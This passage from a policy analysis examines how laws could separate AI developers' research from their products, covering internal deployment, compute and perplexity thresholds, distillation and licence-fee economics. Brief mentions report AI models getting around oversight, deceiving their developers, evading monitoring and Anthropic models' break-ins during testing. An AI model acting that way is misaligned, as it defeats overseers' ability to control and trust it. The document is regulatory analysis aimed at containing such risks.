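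Pistillo warns that this does not settle the question about internal deployment. A developer can have duties during training because it will later sell the model, but a developer that never intends to sell the model can argue that the Act does not cover it at all.

A ring-fence could strengthen that argument. Frontier developers use their internal models to write product code as well as to do research, so they would struggle to claim that a model's sole purpose was scientific research. A research entity that sold nothing would have a better claim. Separating research from products could therefore leave European regulators with less authority over the most capable models, unless legislators also changed the exemption.

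### Three American state laws

Three states have passed comparable laws, but Congress has not. California's governor signed the first, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

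The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer has trained or started training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including the revenue of companies under common control. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

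A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A large developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. Internal use does not trigger this report.

Unlike the European Act, all three laws explicitly mention internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the danger that a model used internally will get around oversight. The table compares the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures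 Act*.

| Duty of a large developer | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework that covers internal use | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
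| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Filing required to develop or operate a frontier model | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

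The public will see little of what the companies report about internal use. SB 53 would originally have made developers publish these risk assessments, but late amendments made the summaries confidential, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even the smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in that much in less than 18 hours. New York made a similar cut, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

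The disclosure statements required by New York and Illinois are the nearest thing to a licence for research. A large developer must have a current statement on file before it can "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. But the statement covers only details such as names, addresses, major owners and contacts. None of the three laws lets officials stop a company from using a model internally on the grounds that it is dangerous.

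The duty to report incidents is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model can count without either, but only if the model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under these definitions, Anthropic probably had no duty to report its models' break-ins during testing in 2026. These thresholds are poorly suited to containment, because regulators would want to know about a stolen model before anyone used it to hurt people.

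Enforcement is another weak point. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois partly addresses this problem with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first to mandate independent safety audits. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. But the audit mainly checks whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

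#### How the laws would apply to a divided company

A group could not avoid the $500 million test by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales, because the test counts the whole group's revenue. But a separately owned laboratory with no customers would not meet the test, however powerful its models were. For example, incident reporting is the only duty in the table that would apply to Safe Superintelligence, even if it trained a frontier model. New York's law originally defined large developers by computing power, which is a better test for such a laboratory.

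The statutes do not define "third party", so it is also unclear whether a research entity would be deploying a model by handing the weights to its sister product entity. If the product entity counts as a third party, the transfer could require a public report. Otherwise, a report would be required only when the product entity offered the model to customers.

### Reasons to hold a model back

If duties begin at release, a developer can avoid them by keeping a model to itself, while still using it to write code and speed up its research. The heavier the duties, the stronger the incentive to do this. The European duties are heavier than those under the state laws, which add little work because a large developer can satisfy the reporting duty with the "system card" that companies already tend to publish with a new model.

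The incentive would be even stronger if a government could delay or refuse a release. The Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from August 2026. A developer that could not sell its model might still be free to use it internally. The standards body that Hassabis proposed would also look at models shortly before release. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write that taking part would eventually become a condition of deployment in the United States. They want companies' agreements with such a body to include access to internal models and several years of funding, so that a company could not quietly withdraw access or funding.

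There is no good evidence that a developer has held a model back to avoid a legal duty. ARI writes that developers have an incentive to keep their internal deployments private, but gives no example of one that did so to avoid a legal duty. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had held models back because of safety or security concerns, or because the models were experiments they had never meant to sell. Delays also occurred before any of these laws was in force. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023.

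That evidence is not very reassuring, because a company that delayed a release for legal reasons would have little reason to say so. A regulator could learn more by checking whether the period of internal use before release changed after a new duty took effect. It would need to know both when internal use began and when the model was released, but the state laws require only the release date in public reports.

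### Regulating the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose *entity-based regulation*, which is already common in banking and insurance. It would avoid having to distinguish research from release by regulating frontier AI companies themselves, whatever they are doing with their models. For example, the rules could apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company would have duties covering its training, testing, security and internal use as well as its products.

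They criticise rules based on how much computing power went into a particular model. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold all three states chose. The count is also hard to define. For example, a regulator would have to decide whether to include a failed training run, or the computing power another model used to produce the training data.

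A rule that covers only individual models would miss some dangers. A developer might have a capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each could seem acceptable when assessed alone, but together they could help someone make a weapon. The rule would also miss poor vetting of staff and the theft of a secret training method.

Under their approach, a developer might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities in anything it was training, storing or using. This duty would apply whether Anthropic's Fable and Mythos were one model or two, and whether or not either was a product. Stricter versions could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, outside safety auditors, or constant inspection like that at nuclear plants.

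The obvious way to evade such a rule is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. So few firms work at the frontier that a sham division would be easy to notice. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to many smaller firms below the threshold, and admit they have no very good answer to it.

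This approach is clearly better than a ring-fence for containment, because the duties would apply to a model wherever the company kept it. The threshold would still matter, as it does for British banks, but a regulator can check annual spending more easily than the purpose of a training run. A spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. But company-wide reporting would not keep a hospital's AI service running if the developer went bankrupt, and a risk officer would still work for a company that wanted to sell its products. The approach would need much stronger rules than disclosure to provide customer protection and commercial insulation.

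The state laws already base coverage on the computing power used to train a model but regulate matters such as internal governance and security. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

### Buffers and early warnings from bank supervision

Another proposal borrows from a different part of banking law. After 2008, regulators paid more attention to *macro-prudential* risks, which build up across many banks even when each looks sound. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies this idea to models that developers use internally. He argues that a way of bypassing one company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' safeguards before any of them can respond.

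The first part of his plan is an early-warning system. Company staff, outside testers and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities, stolen models and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to an expert group with a plan agreed in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot because neither of the two US agencies he has in mind can require these reports.

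The second part would tie safety requirements to three measurements of each model. One estimates how much harm a misaligned model could do:

Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. Suppose a model has an effective training compute of 10²⁷ operations, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach score of 0.1. Multiplying the three numbers gives 8 × 10²⁵. If the company then connects the model to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the result is five times as large, and the company would have to add protections such as tighter network isolation or an independent audit.

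Another measurement counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers with better access. Under Mehta's provisional figures, 1,000 hours with full access to the model's weights would count in full, but 1,000 hours through an ordinary customer connection would count as 200. The last measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were advancing quickly, much as bank regulators can ask for more capital during a lending boom.

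The early-warning system seems the more useful half, because it would address a weakness in the state laws, which collect reports but set no procedure for warning other developers. One problem with the measurements is that an internal model may have few users and still write code for products that hundreds of millions of people use, so its reach could be tiny or enormous depending on how the regulator counts. Another is that the scores are relative. A model's autonomy score would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 if a rival built one twice as autonomous as the previous leader, although the first model could do as much damage as before.

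The comparison with bank capital is also imperfect because capital absorbs losses after they happen, whereas testing hours cannot compensate anyone if a model causes harm. Mehta's buffers are precautions whose size varies with the estimated danger. Banks found ways to reduce their measured risk without reducing their actual risk, such as the conduits they used before 2008, and AI developers would be tempted to do the same.

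### Federal sight of internal models

ARI's plan is closer to ordinary legislation. It defines "deployment" to include internal use, so the same safety standards would apply before and after release. It would cover developers, regardless of revenue, that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Every quarter, these developers would tell the federal government how far they had automated their own research. The reports would include figures that an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of results that a person reviewed. If automation changed materially between reports, developers would have four business days to report the change. ARI modelled these requirements on the regular and urgent reports that listed companies file for investors,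 but most of the information would stay confidential.

This is more demanding than the state laws, which require a summary of whatever assessments a developer has made. Officials would regularly receive the kind of figures that METR could get only with Anthropic's cooperation. Government examiners would also test models and judge whether each company's framework was good enough, which the Illinois law does not require auditors to do.

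In an emergency, senior federal officials could halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. No state law has a similar provision. The plan depends on the government hiring enough people who understand frontier models, and ARI accepts that private examiners may eventually have to do part of the work. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

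These powers would do more for containment than a corporate boundary, because an official could order a company to stop using a model that had never left the research side. They would not change the company's ownership or the pressure to sell products.

### Free speech and limits on research

American laws that restrict research must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. First Amendment objections are strongest when the government tries to keep knowledge secret. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a law that would let officials classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. They expect courts to treat this as a classic prior restraint, a government action that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate,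 and irreparable" threat to public safety, which would be difficult while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

It is less clear how far the protection extends to software. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed in 1996 that the program was speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and the dispute ended before the Supreme Court could rule on the question. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

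They are more optimistic about a law that requires approval before a company releases a model. They think that even if a court decided that releasing a model was speech, it would probably allow a licensing system with proper procedures for developers to challenge a refusal. The greater difficulty would be administrative, because Congress would have to give an agency clear authority, and the agency might take so long to write its rules that the technology had moved on.

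Most of a ring-fence's rules would govern ownership, money, computers and access to weights, so they would be fairly safe from this objection. Limits on what researchers could tell their colleagues would be more vulnerable. A research entity could keep its weights secure while its staff explained to the product entity how to train an equally capable model. If Congress banned such conversations, it would be restricting the exchange of ideas, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

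## What a separation rule for AI companies would have to specify

Existing proposals to split up the AI industry mostly keep research and products together, but they show what makes a boundary easy to enforce and why legislators might hesitate to separate models from products.

### The lines in existing proposals

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models, and applications such as ChatGPT. In a shorter policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, they suggest separating cloud computing from the layers above it. A cloud company with a stake in one developer can favour it over the others, as Microsoft could with OpenAI. Officials enforcing a separation rule would only have to check whether the cloud company was in the forbidden business, whereas a fair-treatment rule would require them to monitor how it treated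 each customer.

*After the AI Crash*, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI" that would impose a similar separation but cover more activities. A company that makes AI models or software could not own data centres, design chips or generate power. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud and its chip business, Amazon would split from its cloud arm, and Nvidia would give up its stakes in AI developers. OpenAI would leave its data-centre ventures but keep its coding product, Codex. The main risk the paper addresses is a financial crash. When suppliers own or fund the developers who buy from them, speculation on models also drives up demand for chips and data centres, and the companies have to convince fewer outside investors that the spending makes sense.

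Besides keeping cloud companies out of AI models, the AI Now Institute suggests making large technology companies sell their cloud businesses.

All these lines are about market power or financial excess. *After the AI Crash* considers a finer split between models and applications but says it may be too difficult at present, because products that developers build on their own models, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, are central to innovation in the industry.

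The proposals could affect safety anyway. A cloud company with no stake in a developer would have less reason to overlook signs of a dangerous training run, and Sitaraman and Narechania suggest that licences could oblige cloud companies to "know their customers", as banks must. Developers might also train smaller models if their suppliers stopped subsidising them. But a laboratory that lost a rich parent company would depend more on sales, and keeping its weights on another company's computers would give thieves another place to steal them from.

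The argument about easy enforcement does not apply well to separating research from products. An inspector can look up a data centre's owner in a land registry, but would find it much harder to decide whether the training run inside it was research.

### What would cross between the two entities

If a law divided an AI developer into a research entity and a product entity under one parent, at least six things would have to pass between the two.

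| What crosses | What a bank-style rule could control | What would be hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Which models may cross, after which tests and on what terms | What happens to a copy after the handover |
| Distilled models | How many of the research model's outputs the product entity may train on | How much capability those outputs carry |
| Staff | Jobs in both entities, shared managers, bonuses tied to sales | What people remember and tell each other |
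| Computing capacity | Separate contracts, reserved capacity, market prices | Security weaknesses in machines that both entities use |
| User data | Which records go back to research, and who approves it | What researchers learn from the records |
| Money | Fees, loans, guarantees and dividends | The fair price of a model that nobody else sells |

Banking rules were made for the last row and would work best there. A law could ban loans and guarantees between the entities outright. The arm's-length test would be harder to apply because developers rarely sell the weights of their best models, whereas unrelated banks lend to each other every day at known rates.

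Giving the product entity its own copy of the weights would protect customers but weaken containment. The research entity could instead keep the only copy and run the model on the product entity's behalf, but then the service would stop if the research entity shut down. Alternatively, an independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy and release it only in a bankruptcy. The custodian would then need security as good as the research entity's, and the product entity would need engineers who could get a very large model running at short notice.

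Whether the two entities can share computing capacity affects cost as well as safety. Suppose customers keep 70,000 of the developer's chips busy in the afternoon but only 30,000 at night. An undivided company can use the other 40,000 for research overnight. After a split, the product entity could still rent those chips to the research entity at a market price, with guaranteed priority for customers. This would protect customers and avoid buying duplicate chips, but it would put unreleased models on machines built to serve the public over the internet.

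User data can serve both safety and capability. The research entity can use records of failed tasks to find where a model is dangerous, but also to train a stronger one. A complete ban on sharing user data would leave the people best able to fix a fault without evidence of it. A narrower rule could allow incident reports to be shared freely but require approval for bulk transfers.

Staff are the hardest to separate. An engineer who moves from the research entity to the product entity brings knowledge of how the research team trained its best model, whereas a trader who moves to a retail bank leaves the trading losses behind. The engineer's knowledge may be most of what the product entity needs.

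### A limit on training compute

The law would also have to say which models belong on each side of the separation. The simplest boundary is a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model, which three American states already have. The developer can estimate that number before training starts, and an inspector can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Developers would also have little room to move a model across the boundary by relabelling it, because the purpose of the training run does not matter.

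Distillation is the main way around a limit on training compute. Suppose the product entity may only have models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The research entity has a model with 1 trillion weights that took 5 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 50 times the limit. It uses this model to generate 2 trillion tokens of worked solutions to problems in programming, science and business, which the product entity could then use to train a model within the limit.

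The product entity then trains a model with 200 billion weights, first on 70 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then on the solutions. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

Ordinary text: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (7 × 10¹³) = 8.4 × 10²⁵

Worked solutions: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁴

The total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new model is legal. A stricter law might also count the computation used to write the solutions. Producing a token takes only about two operations per weight, so this adds 4 × 10²⁴ and brings the total to about 9.0 × 10²⁵, still under the limit.

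Legislators could go further and count the research model's entire training run toward the product model's limit. The product model would then be far over the limit, but so would any model trained on even one page the research model had written, and some of those pages would be on the public web. A better rule would limit how many tokens generated by the research model the product entity could use for training. The research entity would have to keep records of where its outputs went.

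A distilled model usually falls short of the model it learned from, so the compute limit would still have some effect. That effect would shrink over time as developers learned to get more from each operation. If they needed half as many operations each year for the same result, after three years they could build models within the limit that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR's staff who thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

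### A limit on measured capability

A law could instead sort models by what they can do. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed how to measure models' capabilities, although they wanted to slow down frontier AI development rather than divide companies.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model text that was not in its training data and records the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

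Pachocki published the loss (prediction error) of OpenAI's models on internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects the next set of new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on common limits and to cross each one only when they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. A separation rule could use the same measure and require any model below a certain loss to stay in the research entity.

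Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One problem is that loss measures only pretraining, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on how low loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

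Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z. Since −ln 0 is infinite, one such token in the test would make the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it was.

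The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Kaplan's point that developers could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

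#### How much a limit on loss would miss

Ivanov estimated how much progress happens without any improvement in loss. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52 per cent of the usual pace, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent.

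OpenAI's history suggests that the share can be much higher. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. If a legislator had set the limit just beyond GPT-4's loss in 2023, most of OpenAI's models up to late 2025 might have stayed on the product side. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the limit would have started to matter in 2026.

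Ivanov cautions that his result may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if a limit left later training as the only way to improve. The problem could be worse under a ring-fence than under a general slowdown, because the product entity could receive a model whose loss is within the limit and then do the reinforcement learning itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so nobody can compare their numbers directly. This looks like the easiest problem to solve. A regulator could keep a secret collection of recent text and test every model on it, adjusting for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Ivanov made such an adjustment, and his main result hardly changed whether he used web text, code or other material.

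Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are much closer to what a regulator cares about, but a regulator can use them only once a model is at least partly trained, which is late for containment. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

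### A line between types of activity

A third boundary would assign activities to each entity, as British law does when it forbids a ring-fenced bank to trade on its own account. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define the activities that make AI more capable, for a limit on how much computing power companies may use for them. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that would still work if companies described their work differently. Restricting the activities it covered also had to slow progress.

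They note that simply defining everything an AI company does as capability work passes all three tests. Their narrower definition excludes some safety work, some narrow product development and outside access to models. It counts doubtful cases as capability work and treats anything that uses little computing power as negligible. They also say the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which activities improve capability.

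Their preference for including too much makes sense for a limit on computing power, where a mistake uses up some of a company's allowance, but in a ring-fence a mistake would move people and machines into another company. If almost all technical work counted as research, the product entity would have only a sales team, a billing system and some servers.

A team might build 10,000 practice tasks from customers' complaints about an accounting tool and train a model on them. The tool would get better at accounting, and the model would probably also get better at long, careful work with spreadsheets and code. Under a purpose test, the company could call the project research or product development, whichever it preferred. The law could avoid this problem by ignoring purpose, as Britain does with bank trading. It would put all training of general-purpose models in the research entity and let the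 product entity make only small adjustments below a low compute limit.

That would probably be the most workable version of an activity boundary, though companies would press for a higher limit, as British banks have with their planned 10 per cent allowance. It would also put a lot of ordinary product work in the entity meant to be free of commercial concerns.

### A line around who has access

The fourth option is to regulate who can use a model, whatever its purpose. The research entity could keep its strongest models on isolated systems, open only to named staff and approved testers. A model could move to the product entity once it passed the tests for wider access. An inspector could check much of this from login records. The rule would also cover internal deployment, which a rule about sales would miss.

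A separation rule would have to cover software as well as people. Automated agents may use a laboratory's models far more than its staff do, and one agent can pass work to another. If an approved researcher's agent queries the restricted model and sends the answer to an agent in the product entity, that entity receives the model's output without any unauthorised person logging in. The same problem arises when the product entity uses code that the restricted model generated. The rule would need to treat receiving outputs as a form of access, at least when one entity supplies them to the other in bulk.

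An access rule also works badly with a partial release, such as Anthropic's sale of one model as both Fable and Mythos. The law could set conditions for each group of users, but it would then be regulating safeguards, and the corporate boundary would add little.

A legislator could combine these boundaries. A compute limit would identify a large training run before it started, and an access rule would govern the finished model until it passed tests of capability and safety. The law would still need a cap on distillation, because none of the three boundaries would stop a company from training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

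### Who would pay for the research

A company that splits research from products has to decide how much the product entity owes for the models it uses, whereas an undivided company pays for research with whatever money it has. The example below uses invented figures, in billions of dollars a year.

The product entity has revenue of 40 and spends 22 on serving customers and on staff. The research entity costs 30 and can raise 12 from outside investors. It therefore needs a licence fee of 30 − 12 = 18, or 45 per cent of the product entity's revenue.

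| | Fee of 45 per cent | Fee of 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Product entity's revenue | 40 | 40 |
| Serving customers and staff | 22 | 22 |
| Licence fee | 18 | 8 |
| **Left in the product entity** | **0** | **10** |
| Research costs | 30 | 30 |
| Outside capital and licence fee | 30 | 20 |
| **Research shortfall** | **0** | **10** |

In the example, a 20 per cent fee, roughly the share of revenue that OpenAI has reportedly paid Microsoft, leaves research 10 short and the product entity with 10 to spare. The parent could take that 10 as a dividend and invest it in the research entity. If the law allowed this, the size of the fee would hardly matter, because the group could move all its spare cash to research anyway. An effective separation rule would have to limit dividends and new investment as well as the fee.

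The 45 per cent fee balances the two entities' budgets only because the product entity saves nothing. If the law required it to set aside 5 a year as a reserve against losses, research would be short by 5. Customers would be safer, but the research entity would have to raise more from investors or do less research.

OpenAI's real figures are harder to balance. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that the company told investors its revenue rose nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would match the 40 in the example, but the loss would be almost 44, compared with the example's 12.

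The reported loss also leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay for the quarter, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. An operating loss can differ from cash spent, so OpenAI may have needed more or less new money than these figures imply. However, the adjusted loss fell in one quarter from about $1.50 to $1.09 for every dollar of revenue.

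No public figure shows how OpenAI's costs divide between research and serving customers. If OpenAI, like the imaginary company, spent 55 per cent of its revenue on staff and serving customers, its products would have left $4.5 billion for research in the quarter. Research would have cost $15.4 billion, so outside money would have had to cover about 70 per cent of it, compared with 40 per cent at the imaginary company. The true split could be quite different. But whatever the split, a licence fee low enough for the product entity to avoid a loss could not have paid all of OpenAI's research costs, so an independent research entity would have depended heavily on investors.

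#### Whether the fee restores commercial pressure

A fee based on revenue gives the research entity a financial interest in sales. Suppose its safety staff want to delay a model by six months, which would cost the product entity $4 billion in sales. If the fee were 45 per cent of revenue, the research entity would lose $1.8 billion, or 6 per cent of its annual budget. Its directors would know this when they voted on the delay, even if they had no contact with sales staff.

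A fixed fee would remove that immediate loss but put more risk on the product entity. If revenue fell from 40 to 36 and other costs stayed at 22, the product entity would have 14 to pay a fee of 18. The shortfall of 4 would be bad for the customers the ring-fence is supposed to protect. The pressure on research would also return whenever the fee was up for renewal. Google's abandoned 2018 terms would have fixed DeepMind's funding for ten years, and the sum looked small long before the ten years were over.

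Legislators could charge every AI seller a levy and divide the money among research laboratories, so that no laboratory's income depended on its corporate group's next product launch. Officials would then have to decide how much each laboratory should get, and the companies would lobby them over it, so political pressure would replace some of the commercial pressure.

Sam Altman had called advertising in a chatbot a "last resort", but Landymore notes that OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 and said in August that it was on course for $1 billion a year. This shows that a company's stated reluctance may not last when it needs revenue. A research entity that depended on licence fees would also need revenue, although the advertising decision concerned a product and does not show that OpenAI weakened its safety research to earn money.

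The fee would still make it harder to cut safety funding unnoticed. In an undivided company, an executive can move money away from a safety team without telling anyone outside. With a written licence, a fixed price and separate directors, a regulator, and perhaps investors, could see a similar cut.

### The design against the three purposes

This design is best at protecting customers. If the research entity went bankrupt and the fee stopped, the product entity in the example would have $18 billion a year left after its running costs, which it could use to license a newer model from another developer. The law would have to ensure that the existing licence survived the bankruptcy, since creditors would want to collect the fee or sell the models to the highest bidder.

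The protection would not last as long as in banking. A retail bank can take deposits and make loans for decades without an investment bank, but an AI service with no new models could start losing customers to better services within months. The ring-fence would therefore mainly allow time to find another supplier, which would still greatly benefit a hospital that needed to keep its system running for a year.

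The research entity would be only weakly insulated from commercial pressure as long as a common parent controlled its board and budget. The rule would also have to specify whether the product entity could buy models from the research entity's rivals. If it could, it might threaten to leave whenever the research entity delayed a release, but a ban would leave customers dependent on a supplier with no reason to hurry, even to fix faults. Separate ownership would end the parent's control, but the product entity could still press for faster releases, because a customer that provides 60 per cent of a laboratory's money has a great deal of influence over it.

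Containment would depend almost entirely on the access rules and the security behind them. The corporate split might help a little by giving one company sole permission to hold the strongest models, so that inspectors would know where to go. But it could also weaken containment if it gave the research entity a stronger claim to legal exemptions for research. Licensing would be a more direct tool. Governments license airline pilots and nuclear power plants partly to ensure safe operation, and Sitaraman and Narechania write that licensing could also apply to some foundation models. A licence could set security and testing conditions whether or not the holder also sold products.

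### Developers outside the rule

A national law could require every company that sells to local customers, including foreign developers, to show that its models came from a research entity that met the rules. It could not easily cover a developer that only did research abroad. A domestic company might respond by moving its largest training runs abroad and bringing back distilled models, which would be both migration and relabelling.

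Open-weight models do not fit the design, because publishing the weights makes research and release happen together and lets anyone run the model without a licence from either entity. A strictly applied access boundary would amount to a ban on publishing models above the line. Such a ban would have a clear safety purpose, since nobody can recall published weights, but legislators should debate it openly rather than adopt it as a side effect of a rule about company structure. It also would not bind publishers abroad.

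Open-weight models could also undermine the research entity's funding. In the example, the product entity needs $40 billion of revenue to cover its costs and the full fee. A rival with the same running costs and a free model needs only $22 billion, so it could charge 45 per cent less and still break even. An undivided developer faces the same competition, because it also has to recover its research costs. But a separate product entity could save its business by switching to the free model, and its directors might have a duty to consider doing so. If it switched, the research entity would lose 60 per cent of its funding.

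How likely that is depends on how good the free models are. By Ivanov's figures, the best open-weight reasoning models improve by 13.3 points a year, compared with 16.6 in Epoch's trend for the frontier as a whole. The comparison is rough because the two trends may not cover the same period, but it suggests that open-weight models are improving quickly while the gap slowly widens. Customers with difficult work would probably keep paying for the best model, but those with only routine office tasks would have less reason to. The research entity could therefore lose part of its income well before open-weight models caught up with its own.
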